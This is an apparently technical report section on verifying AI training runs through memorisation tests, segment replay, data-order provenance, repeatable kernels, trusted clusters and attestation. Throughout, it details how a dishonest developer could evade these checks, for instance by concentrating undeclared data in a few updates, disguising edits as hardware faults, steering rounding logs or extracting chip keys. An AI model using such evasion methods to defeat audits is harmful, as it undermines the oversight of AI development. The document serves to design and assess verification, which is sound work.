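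The researchers then constructed several kinds of false transcript to see which tests flagged them. Besides memorisation and replay, they checked the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, which is usually similar from one segment to the next.

| What was false | Memorisation tests | Distance between checkpoints | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different runs presented as one | Caught | Caught | Not tried |
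| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | Caught | Evaded by design | Not tried |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data skipped | Caught | Not reported | Not tried |
| 5% or 50% undeclared data added to one segment | Missed | Caught | Caught |

In the transcript that joined two runs, the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the data from before the join. The invented checkpoints had a perfectly smooth loss curve but lacked the usual peak in memorisation, and only 1% of the data was needed to see this. In the skipping experiment, the limit $\lambda$ was close to zero for the honest segment and clearly higher even when only 5% of the data was missing. The limit was too loose to be useful for the smallest Pythia model, but for the largest it was still only about 5% with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, so the test would still work if developers saved checkpoints less often.

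The memorisation tests cannot detect undeclared data, because the verifier can only measure the loss on documents it knows about. A developer could train on everything in the transcript and also on a forbidden collection. In the experiment, the researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% program code to one segment, and the memorisation plots looked the same as those of an honest run. But the weights had moved further than in neighbouring segments, and a replay with only the declared data ended clearly outside the normal scatter. On the smallest Pythia model, replay detected an addition of about 3%.

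If a developer adds a lot of data to one segment, that segment's distance stands out and the verifier knows to replay it. If the developer adds data to every segment, all the distances grow together and none stands out. The protocol therefore also replays some randomly chosen segments, any of which would reveal this kind of cheating. A modest addition to a few segments will probably escape both checks, because it causes no visible jump in distance and a random sample is unlikely to include those segments.

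Liu and Sharma compared their method with these tests. By replaying 1% of updates, they almost always detected undeclared additions in amounts that earlier research had found were enough to corrupt a model's behaviour, whereas the 2023 tests could not detect additions reliably. Memorisation tests are still useful for narrowing down which segments to replay, especially if the verifier comes in after the run has ended. Even for that purpose they have limits, because the effect faded toward the end of the runs, when the learning rate was low, and Choi and colleagues did not test it on image models, which often train on the same data many times.

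### Checking a record without its data

Sometimes the developer can't show the training data, for instance because they contain medical records. For disputes about who owns a model, Chang and colleagues propose a check in which the verifier sees the checkpoints and the training program but not the data. The verifier takes a stretch of the recorded run and searches for artificial data that would move the weights along the same path. It then trains new models on these artificial data and tests them on a small set of real examples. If the record is genuine, the path contains information about the real data, so the artificial data should help the new models do well on the test. A path that a thief made up to lead to the stolen weights contains less of this information. The verifier awards the model to the claimant whose record produces the most accurate new models.

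Chang and colleagues derive this by analysing whole classes of false record rather than individual tricks. In one class, the cheater manipulates the training program so that it steers toward the stolen model regardless of the data. In the other, the cheater invents or omits the data. In their experiments, the check identified the true owner against examples of both classes, including some that had defeated earlier schemes, and worked better with larger models and more complex data.

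The check has two drawbacks for oversight. It ranks rival claims, but a regulator usually has only one record to judge. It also assumes a thief who wants to spend less than honest training would cost. A developer who lies about its own training run has real checkpoints, so the verifier would still recover good-quality artificial data from them. The verifier might be able to examine that data for signs of forbidden material, but Chang and colleagues designed the method for a different purpose.

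### Data order as evidence of descent

A transcript can also help its owner find out whether someone else's model descends from their own. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use an effect that Choi and colleagues had observed, in which a finished model retains data from the end of its training slightly better than data from the beginning. If the owner shuffled the data at random, no independent model should show this pattern for the owner's training order.

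The owner takes a sample of $n$ training sequences $x_1, \dots, x_n$, looks up the step $t_j$ at which the original model saw each one, and asks the suspect model $\mu$ how probable it finds them. The test statistic is

$$\phi = \rho\big(\{\log \mu(x_j)\},\ \{t_j\}\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the later sequence is always the more probable one and about 0 if the order makes no difference. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them unmistakable. With 10,000 sequences, a correlation of 0.01 is only one standard deviation from zero and could easily be chance. With a million sequences it is ten standard deviations. Subtracting the predictions of an unrelated model, which shows how difficult each text is in general, reduces the necessary sample to about a tenth.

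Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The weakest results came from small models, where the later training that obscured their origin had also badly damaged their quality. The test still worked on an OLMo model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data. The test doesn't require the suspect model's weights or its developer's cooperation, and if the exact probabilities aren't available, a verifier can estimate them from the model's answers.

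Sometimes the owner has only text that the suspect model may have written, such as social media posts. The owner can compare phrases in the text with the training data, in the order the data was used, but this requires several hundred thousand tokens of text. A few hundred tokens are enough if the owner repeats the last part of training with the data in a different order and checks which version of the model assigns the text a higher probability. For a large model, this retraining takes a lot of computation.

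The test also confirmed the suspected mix-up in EleutherAI's data. The predictions of the "deduplicated" Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights follow the order of the ordinary Pile, and the probability of that happening by chance is about $10^{-60}$. This is much stronger evidence than the outsider got by replaying the model's first steps, and it didn't require reproducing the original chip layout.

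This test is a narrower check than replay, though. A strong correlation shows that a model has learned from a particular run, but not that the rest of the transcript is true or complete. It can support a claim of ownership, or expose a developer who started from another company's model and claimed to have started from random weights. Only a party with the ordered data can run the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who keeps its data secret disclose the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so outsiders can run the test on that part.

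## What if the same training step gives different numbers on different machines?

An honest developer's record can fail a replay because different machines round at different points in a calculation. The verifier can tolerate the differences, or the two sides can remove them. To remove them, the developer either fixes the order of every addition or records how its chips rounded. Both methods slow down training, but they let the verifier compare hashes instead of measuring how far apart the results are.

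### Why the order of additions matters

A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit values are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

On paper the two sums are the same. In a training run, three things can change the order of the additions.

One cause is timing. A chip divides a long sum among many processing units. In the fastest mode, each unit adds its part to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order of the additions can differ between two runs on the same chip. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the same gradient calculation ten times. The largest deviation in any gradient value averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005.

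The choice of kernel also matters, because software often splits the sum differently for inputs of different sizes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that a language model can answer the same prompt differently depending on how many other requests the server processes with it.

The third is the type of chip. Chips have different numbers of processing units and different amounts of fast memory, so software divides the work differently on each. Even the random numbers can differ. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) gave five types of Nvidia chip the same seed. The chips produced identical series of up to 40,960 values, but at 40,961 one of the older chips gave a different result, so they had to generate longer series in pieces.

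These differences grow because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier on three types of chip with the same software, seed and data order. The finished models classified 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7% of the test images correctly, and their weights drifted further apart as training went on. But rounding moved the weights much less than changing the order of the data did. They found that the weights of models trained on different chips ended 1.1 apart on average, while those of models trained on the same data in different orders ended 133 apart.

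### Accepting small differences

That gap makes a tolerance workable. The developer can train at full speed with ordinary software, and the verifier can use other chips, as in the distance test for replayed segments. But a dishonest developer can make a much smaller change than reordering all the data, and any change whose effect is smaller than the tolerance passes.

The verifier can use a tighter tolerance if it compares smaller pieces of the calculation, because rounding differences build up over fewer steps. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each operation in a network, such as a matrix multiplication, using both a mathematical bound on the rounding error and errors measured on real chips. A change can then stay hidden only if it falls within the rounding noise of every operation the verifier checks.

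Liu and Sharma tested how much a cheat could do within a tolerance. Their system records a fingerprint of the weights at every update, computed by projecting the weights onto fixed random directions. The researchers tried to change how a model with 100 million weights behaved on chosen texts while keeping the fingerprint within about one part in 100,000. The fingerprint exposed the change in every result they report. They designed these attacks themselves, so a better one may exist.

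### Fixing the order on one kind of chip

If every processing unit adds its part in a fixed order, the same chip always gives the same result, but the units have to wait their turn. The slowdown is largest in attention, the part of a transformer that relates the tokens of a text to one another. Qiang and colleagues found that fixing the order reduced the speed of attention's gradient calculation by up to 37.9% in a widely used kernel. Other operations, such as matrix multiplication, need little change in large training runs.

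Much of the waiting comes from a poor schedule. Suppose four units each contribute to four sums. If all of them start with the first sum, three have to wait. Qiang and colleagues start unit 1 on sum 1, unit 2 on sum 2, and so on, and then move every unit to the next sum. No two units work on the same sum at once, and each sum still receives its parts in the same order every time. Together with a second schedule for language models, this made the gradient calculation up to 1.28 times as fast as the existing fixed-order version. The average gain for a whole layer, which includes other operations, was about 5%. In one test on very long inputs, the schedule made the calculation slower, because signals between 128 units took longer than the waiting they saved.

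Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the total slowdown on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 chips. Making training exactly repeatable added 1.6% to the training time with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, which would put its slowdown at the upper end of this range. But attention makes up a smaller share of the work in a larger model at the same sequence length, so the slowdown might be smaller.

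These measurements don't cover tensor parallelism, which splits each layer among several chips. Large runs often use it, and the chips then have to add up their partial results at every layer. With Nvidia's standard communication software, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues could make large sums of this kind repeatable within a server only by giving up 64% or 89% of the bandwidth. They write in one place that the 64% loss could add 6 to 10% to the time of a training step, and in another that the effect is probably small because the chips can calculate while they communicate. Nobody has measured this effect in a full training run. A program written for one fixed arrangement of eight chips might avoid most of the loss, but they have not built one.

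The slowdown from repeatable kernels also depends on how much work a developer puts into them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built repeatable kernels for all stages of training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". It wanted them for debugging and for consistent behaviour between the stages, so a verifier may not have to persuade every developer to adopt them.

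The slowdown was much larger for *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run designed to be fully auditable. On one server, its repeatable kernels reached only 3.3% of the chips' theoretical speed, about a tenth of what optimised ordinary kernels achieve. On six servers, the run was about five times as slow as with PyTorch, the usual training software. That figure understates the difference, because a slow network was limiting PyTorch's speed.

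Fixing the order of addition can slow reinforcement learning even more, because one program generates the model's attempts and another trains on them. According to *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), making both programs add numbers in the same order can reduce training speed by up to 91%.

### Repeating the result on another chip

A verifier may not have the developer's type of chip, especially years later or in a country that can't buy it. Gensyn, a company that builds a network for training models on strangers' computers, has the same problem. Its paper *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library of operations that add numbers in the same order on every chip. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. RepOps lets the chip calculate the entries in any order but adds the terms of each entry one after another.

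RepOps relies on the chips following the same arithmetic standard. Nvidia's chips generally do so for 32-bit numbers, but support is less widespread for the 16-bit numbers that developers use to save time and memory. The version of RepOps published in 2025 handles only 32-bit numbers and models that run on a single chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel differ in how they group additions and treat very small numbers.

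Srivastava and colleagues let each chip add numbers in its own order and correct the resulting rounding differences afterward. The developer calculates with more digits than the final model needs (64 bits instead of 32 in their experiments), then rounds each layer's result to 32 bits. The chips' results differ only in the last of the extra digits, so rounding nearly always removes the difference.

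Rounding fails to remove the difference when a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. Suppose both parties round to two decimal places. The developer's chip calculates 0.12499, which rounds to 0.12, but the auditor's chip calculates 0.12501, which rounds to 0.13. The developer therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor follows the log and rounds down to 0.12 too.

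But copying the developer's rounding direction gives the wrong result when the two machines' values fall on either side of a permitted one. If the developer gets 0.12001 and rounds down to 0.12, an auditor who gets 0.11999 and also rounds down ends up with 0.11. For values this close to a permitted result, the developer logs "ignore" and the auditor rounds to the nearest permitted value as usual. The method works if the developer sets the threshold for "ignore" correctly and the two chips never differ by more than the method allows. Arun and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee the chips will stay within that limit.

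Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, which they trained further on Shakespeare. They used three Nvidia chips, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. Every pair of chips produced identical weights throughout training. The compressed logs took 91 to 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 MB for GPT-2.

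| Method | Test | Extra time for the developer | Extra time for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order on one chip type (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 7 billion weights, eight H100 chips | 1.6–8.2% | Not reported |
| Fixed order on all chips (Arun and colleagues) | 1 billion weights, one A100 chip | 67% | Not reported |
| Fixed order on all chips (Arun and colleagues) | 1 billion weights, one T4 chip | 374% | Not reported |
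| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | ResNet-50, 23 million weights | 17% | 29% |
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPT-2, 117 million weights | 38% | 69% |

Storing the logs would be a serious problem for a large model. Each GPT-2 step used only 512 tokens, so the log took about 35 KB per token. At that rate, the log for Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion tokens would fill about 550 PB, more than twice the capacity of Meta's storage system. That estimate is probably low, because a network that large produces far more results per token than GPT-2. A developer that can repeat its own calculation exactly could avoid storing the full log by regenerating it only for the segments a verifier picks.

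Almost all of the log is also unnecessary. For GPT-2, the developer recorded about 92 million decisions per step, and the auditor needed about 21 of them. Srivastava and colleagues don't yet know how to predict which ones it will need. In these tests, rounding more coarsely, to 27 bits instead of 32, removed the need for corrections and barely affected the quality of the models. The researchers have not adapted the method to training spread over several chips.

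A dishonest developer could use the log to cheat. When a value is near a rounding boundary, the auditor follows the choice the developer logged, so the developer could try different combinations of choices and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the developer little control, because each choice changes only a last digit and the data and settings still have to be right. They also argue that a client who would accept any random data order has no reason to worry about changes this small. That argument is weaker when the rules fix the data order, as they do when the developer has to compute the seed from the dataset. How far a developer could steer a model through rounding choices is an open question.

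### Finding the first step that differs

Exact repeatability also lets a referee settle disputes by recomputing a single step. Suppose a developer and an auditor each run the same 1,000 steps from the same checkpoint and get different weights at the end. Either could be lying. They compare their hashes for step 500. If the hashes match, the first difference comes later, so they compare step 750 next; otherwise they compare step 250. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so after ten they know the first step where their results differ. The referee recomputes that step from the weights just before it, which both sides accept, and sees whose result is right.

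Srivastava and colleagues use a Merkle tree of checkpoints for this search. Both sides commit to the top hash before the search begins, so neither can change its account as the search narrows. Twenty-one comparisons would be enough to search all 1.15 million steps of a run like Llama's. The procedure also protects the developer from false accusations, because the auditor has to name a step that the referee can check.

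Storing a hash for every step would be slow for large models, so Arun and colleagues search in stages. The two sides first compare 20 checkpoints. They then re-run the disputed twentieth of the training, save 20 more checkpoints within it, and repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to a single step. In total, each side repeats less than 6% of the run. With 100 checkpoints per stage, each side would repeat about 1%, but the checkpoints would take up more space.

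A single step of a large model may still be too large for the referee to recompute, so Arun and colleagues also search within the step. Each side lists the operations with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first entry that differs. If the sides disagree about which operation comes next or where its inputs came from, the referee can settle the dispute using the agreed model description and the hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The largest operation in most language models can be split into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory, so an ordinary computer could recompute it.

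Gensyn's customers would have at least two providers run the whole job, which at least doubles the cost. A regulator that replays single segments can use the same search within a segment that fails. This would be especially useful in disputes between rival states, since a third country could decide who was right without owning a data centre or trusting either side. The procedure can't expose a false result if both parties report it.

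Without exact repeatability, the search would find the first rounding difference. *TAO* avoids this by setting limits for each operation and ignoring differences within them. It therefore needs no special kernels, but a cheat can still alter results within those limits.

### When the chip made a mistake

Silent hardware faults cause more trouble when the verifier demands an exact match, because one wrong bit changes the hash, while a tolerance may hide a small fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 faults in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. If these fell at random and all affected the weights, between 10% and 64% of that run's 975 segments would contain at least one. A verifier who replayed 300 segments of an honest record would then see about 30 to 190 fail.

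The verifier's own chips can make mistakes too, but a second replay should reveal them. If the fault was in the original run, the verifier can search within the step to narrow the mismatch to one operation. A fault would typically produce one wrong output there, and the rest of the step would be computed correctly from that output, whereas training on different data would change results throughout the step. A developer whose training is repeatable could also re-run its own steps, find the faults before the verifier does, and list them in the transcript.

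But a dishonest developer could list deliberate changes as faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest looking for statistical differences between the two, since real faults should either be random or follow known causes such as overheating and defective memory. Such a test would need data on how current chips fail, which researchers still have to collect. Without that data, a verifier has to decide how many mismatches to accept, and a developer who knows the limit can keep its deliberate changes within it.

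## Can the check run on hardware that both sides trust?

To replay a segment, someone has to load the developer's data, weights and code into a computer. Few companies would hand these to an inspector, and a state might refuse outright. But if both sides trust the computer, the verifier only needs to know whether the check passed and doesn't have to see the files.

### A cluster that answers pass or fail

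Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that is cut off from outside networks and can run short stretches of training. Long before any files reach the cluster, the developer starts sending the verifier hashes of the settings, the data points in order and the checkpoints, at regular intervals. The verifier uses these hashes to pick the segments to replay and a random sample of the training data to test against the agreed rules. The developer may also have to disclose the distances between neighbouring checkpoints, so that the verifier can decide which segments to examine.

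On an agreed date, the verifier enters the chosen hashes into the cluster and the developer loads the matching files. The verifier's program then does the following:

1. It hashes every file and stops if a hash differs from the one the developer reported.
2. It replays the chosen segments and measures how far the results lie from the record. If an inspector found a snapshot of weights on one of the developer's chips, the replay also has to come within a set distance of that snapshot.
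3. It tests the agreed rules. For example, it might search the data sample for code that exploits security holes, or run a benchmark on the final checkpoint.
4. It reports "passed" or "failed".

A failure leads to an investigation, since rounding or a faulty chip can also cause one.

The verifier has to trust that the cluster computes correctly, and the developer has to trust that it leaks nothing. Shavit therefore proposes letting the developer confirm that the cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it jointly. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative, but in 2023 judged them too slow for long series of updates to billions of weights.

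For a run like Llama 3.1 405B's, the cluster would have to be fairly large. Replaying 300 segments of 1.6 billion tokens takes about 3% of the original computation, which would keep 1,000 H100 chips busy for about a month. At \$30,000 each, the chips would cost \$30 million. A much smaller cluster would take longer, and one with fewer than about 70 chips, each with 80 GB of memory, couldn't hold a full 5.7 TB checkpoint. Because the cluster has no permanent storage, the developer would also have to load about 11 TB of checkpoints for every segment. Meta split its batches among up to 16,384 chips, so a cluster of 1,000 would have to add up the gradients in the same groups as the original run or accept rounding differences.

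The cluster is a further cost on top of storing checkpoints and pausing chips for snapshots. Shavit expects all these costs to grow in proportion to the developer's computing power, and thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

### Guards for both sides

Baker and colleagues divide the work of securing the cluster between the two sides. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips, since it fears a rigged result. To prevent theft, the developer controls what leaves the building. Its guards search the operators on their way out, watch what appears on the screens, and make sure that no cable or radio signal carries data away, which may require a Faraday cage (a metal shell that blocks radio waves). A guard could take a bribe, but the developer already runs that risk in its own data centres.

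This division also means that the verifier should provide the hardware, because a developer could supply rigged chips that make any record pass. The verifier could hide a transmitter in its equipment, but the transmitter would be of little use inside a sealed room.

A fixed program can only run the tests that the verifier thought of in advance. Human auditors inside the cluster could follow up an odd result, but they would remember what they saw after they left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using staff who live on site and have little outside contact. Baker and colleagues also consider using AI agents as auditors, because an agent can design new tests as it goes and the operators can erase its memory afterwards. But both sides would have to trust the agent as well.

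The remaining software is also a problem. Linux, a common operating system, has millions of lines of code, and people have found over 1,000 security holes in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues think a verification cluster could manage with far less code, since it doesn't need a graphical interface or most device drivers. Some open-source hypervisors, programs that keep different tasks on a computer separate, have only tens of thousands of lines. Experts might be able to prove mathematically that a system that small does what it should.

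### Whose chips?

A replay matches the record most closely when it runs on the type of chip that the developer used. Shavit therefore suggests one trusted cluster for each type of chip, but acknowledges that these may be hard to maintain. The problem is harder between rival states. Suppose an American verifier wants to check a model that a Chinese developer trained on Huawei chips. The verifier could build its cluster from Huawei chips too, but a hidden circuit in them might detect the test and return the expected result.

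Baker and colleagues suggest several partial remedies. The verifier could have the developer convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts, and check that the results roughly agree. It could also use the suspect chips only for the training calculations and trusted equipment for everything else, including the network. As a last resort, it could simulate the suspect chip in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computing as using the chip itself. A single step of Llama's training took about 27 chip-hours, so simulating one would take the equivalent of about 270,000 chip-hours. That makes simulating whole segments impractical, though simulating one disputed operation might be feasible.

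Alternatively, Shavit proposes that the developer run the large replays. It would recompute a segment in its own data centre and save extra checkpoints, much as Choi and colleagues suggest. The trusted cluster would then only have to check the results, so it could be smaller and easier to maintain.

### Training code that doesn't train

Even on trustworthy hardware, the cluster runs a training program that the developer wrote. A dishonest developer could hide finished weights in the "training data" and write the program to copy them into the model at the right moment. The replay would then match the record even though no training had taken place.

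To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would require the program to have the structure of ordinary training:

$$g_i = \nabla_W L\big(f_{W_i}(X_i)\big), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is the batch, $f$ the network, $L$ the loss, $g_i$ the gradient and $u$ the rule that turns gradients into a change of the weights. The verifier runs each part separately, with only the inputs it needs. The part that changes the weights receives the gradients but never the batch, so it can't copy weights out of the data. The rule $u$ also has to be short, for instance under 10,000 characters, which leaves no room to hide billions of weights. The verifier can also compute the gradient with its own routine and check whether the results agree.

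A developer could then cheat only through the code for the network and the loss function. Baker and colleagues propose having an AI model inspect that code, and they also rely on the rules for random starting weights and data order. Developers might have to supply a second version of their program for the check, because the fastest code is rarely divided so cleanly into separate parts.

### Secrets like weapons sites

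In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed building a small trusted cluster among the open tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, dated November 2024, rates the feasibility of a mutually trusted data centre as "medium" and estimates that developing one would take one to six years. New AI chips might be necessary because rivals would struggle to trust existing ones. With enough political will, inspectors and guards could replace some of the missing technology.

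According to the same report, model weights and code could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons if states ever have to verify each other's AI projects. The law can force a company to use a regulator's cluster, but a government may refuse to load such secrets into equipment that its rival supplied and operates, even if it can post its own guards there. It might find a cluster on its own territory easier to accept, and Baker and colleagues allow for trusted chips on the developer's site. The verifier would then have to protect its equipment in a building that the other side controls.

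### A protected area inside the chip

Many processors, and some AI chips, can already run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. This area is called a trusted execution environment, and chipmakers sell the technology as "Confidential Computing". The chip typically encrypts the program's memory or isolates it from the rest of the machine. A related feature, secure boot, lets the chip start only with approved system software.

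Attestation lets someone confirm remotely which program a chip is running. Suppose both sides have read and approved a program that replays segments. The developer starts it in the protected area of one of its own chips, and the verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip hashes the loaded program, then signs the hash and the number with a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If the developer changed even one line, the hashes differ. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old attestation.

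When the program finishes, the chip signs the result as well. The developer's files never leave its data centre, and the replay runs on the right type of chip. Neither side has to build a cluster. But the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, so an American verifier would have to trust Huawei if the replay ran on a Huawei chip.

Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety tests on AI models. These tests examine finished models. To link a tested model to its training, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests hashing its weights inside the protected area during the test, then comparing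 the hash with those of the model in use and the end point of a partly replayed training run. The paper describes the technology as close to ready for this, though it may not be secure enough against a state.

### Certificates for a whole run

Chips could also attest to the training as it happens. At the end of a run, they would sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced the model. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version of this and sketch what a complete one would need.

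The developer would first declare where in the chips' memory the weights and data will be. Because a developer could disguise forbidden weights as harmless output, the system software would have to check this declaration by monitoring activity inside the cluster, such as the operations that combine gradients from many chips. Identifying deliberately obscured weights and data remains an open problem.

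A developer might also throw away the certificate of a forbidden run. To detect this, each chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only the system software can change, and the verifier could compare the count with the certificates it received. The chips would also have to check one another's certificates, since a developer could mix in chips that don't log anything. Confidential Computing would encrypt traffic between chips, so the network taps that are supposed to record the traffic couldn't read it unless the developer shared the keys with equipment it supervises.

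### When the owner has a screwdriver

Attestation depends on the chip's private key staying secret. A developer that extracts the key can sign a statement that a program ran when it didn't, and the verifier, who sees only a valid signature, can't tell that the statement is false. A developer has unlimited physical access to the chips it owns, and according to Shavit, hardware experts generally accept that someone with such access can defeat a chip's attestation.

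The security record of existing products isn't encouraging. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a component in which Intel computers store keys, even though it had a high security certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security technology. Some products have improved. For example, publicly known methods of breaking iPhone security now work only on phones whose software is years out of date. But the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed would like part of the chip to be devoted entirely to security, whereas Nvidia's AI chips use a processor that also has other jobs.

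Chipmakers can fix some flaws with new software, but not flaws in the circuits. Replacing four million H100 chips at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion. A trusted cluster needs far fewer chips, so replacing them when someone finds a flaw would cost much less.

Inspections can deter a developer who fears exposure, because most physical attacks leave damage. They are less effective against a flaw that the developer can exploit through software. Governments that distrust a chip's designer also need to know that the design contains no back door. Shavit recommends open designs for the part of the chip that guards the keys. By 2023, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to use one such design, called Caliptra. Outsiders can examine an open design, but they must also confirm that the finished chips follow it, which they can do by taking apart a random sample and scanning the chips layer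 by layer.

Another approach leaves the AI chip unchanged and puts a separate, simpler processor next to it, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The small processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared training run. Both sides could examine this processor much more thoroughly than a whole AI chip, but they would also have to trust the enclosure.

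### A logger beside the trainer

Liu and Sharma take the idea of attesting a run furthest in practice. Their system, Training Witnesses, is the sealed program that replays randomly chosen updates while the developer trains. It needs no special hardware, and it logs every update, including those it doesn't replay.

Before training, the system extracts the update step as a closed program, which can read nothing but the weights, the optimiser state and the batch. The logger records a hash of this program and of the starting state. It also measures the program's size, because a developer could otherwise hide training data in the code. It then makes these entries for every update:

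| Entry | How the logger makes it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before and after | Projects them onto fixed random directions and hashes the result | Exposes swapped or edited weights |
| Optimiser state before and after | Hashes it with fresh random numbers | Exposes a swapped state |
| Batch | Hashes the whole batch and every short run of tokens in it | Fixes the declared data and makes them searchable |
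| Decision to replay | Draws a random number from the entries above and a secret | Prevents the developer from knowing which updates are safe to falsify |
| Result of the replay, if drawn | Runs the closed program again and compares | Exposes undeclared data or a different update rule |

The entries form a hash chain. The logger signs each one with a key it uses only once, so the developer can't change an entry and recompute the rest.

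Hashing short runs of tokens lets a verifier search for a text. For example, if runs are three tokens long and the batch contains the tokens 5, 2, 7, 4, then with a base of 10 the first run gives $5 \cdot 100 + 2 \cdot 10 + 7 = 527$ and the second gives 274. Dividing by 101 leaves remainders of 22 and 72, which are the hashes. The real system uses longer runs and a far larger divisor. A verifier with a benchmark question computes its hashes the same way and looks for them in the log. If they are missing, that exact text wasn't in the declared data, though a paraphrase might have been. At 8 bytes per hash, this part of the log would take about 125 TB for Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, twice as much as the tokens themselves.

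### Why a projection?

Hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, so the logger hashes a much smaller summary. Suppose a row of three weights contains 2, 5 and 1, and the summary is their sum, 8. Changing one weight changes the sum, so someone who wants to hide the change has to alter at least one other weight. Liu and Sharma use many random directions instead of a single sum. They prove that with $l$ directions per row, any edit to a row that leaves its summary unchanged must alter at least $l + 1$ of its weights.

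At a replayed update, the logger also compares one weight chosen at random. For an edit that leaves the summary and the optimiser state unchanged, this gives

$$P(\text{undetected}) \leq 1 - p\,\frac{G}{N}$$

where $p$ is the share of updates replayed, $N$ the number of weights in the model, and $G$ the smallest number of weights such an edit can alter. (The formula omits the negligible chance of breaking the hashes.)

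This guarantee is very weak for small edits. With 100 million weights, 10 directions and replays of 1% of updates, an edit to a single row has to alter only 11 weights. The formula then guarantees only about a one-in-a-billion chance of detection. Liu and Sharma rely on experiments to show that such edits don't matter. In a model with 100 million weights, the targeted changes that escaped the summary didn't change the most likely next tokens.

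Training on undeclared data is much easier to detect. With an optimiser such as Adam, it also changes the optimiser's running averages, which the logger compares in full whenever it replays an update. Each falsified update then has a 1% chance of exposure, so the overall chance of detection rises with every update the developer falsifies.

### Tests on one and two chips

Liu and Sharma also tested what happens when a developer secretly removes declared sequences or replaces some with others. They spread these changes evenly over the run. With 1% of updates replayed, the logger detected them as reliably as undeclared additions, and the detection rates closely matched the theory.

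A developer could reduce the risk of getting caught by packing the forbidden data into a few updates. At Llama's batch size, ten updates hold 160 million tokens, and a logger that replays 1% of updates would have a chance of only $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, of catching at least one of the ten. To raise this to 95%, it would have to replay about 26% of all updates. Larger models are more exposed to this trick because they train on larger batches, while the number of documents needed to poison a model seems to stay nearly constant.

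The slowdown of up to 19% comes from tests with models of 1 and 2 billion weights on two Nvidia H100 chips. Training with the logger also used up to 11% more of the chips' memory. Most of the delay comes from copying the optimiser state and writing the log, and little of it from the replays themselves. To save chip memory, the system copies the optimiser state to the server's ordinary memory and doesn't keep the old weights. If it needs them for a replay, it recovers them by subtracting the update from the new weights. The logger didn't affect the training itself in a short trial on the same hardware, where the losses were identical with and without it.

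A 19% slowdown would add about 11 days to a two-month run. The slowdown could be smaller in large runs, because the system can copy data while the chips wait for one another. It could also be larger, because it was measured on only two chips and Meta used 16,384.

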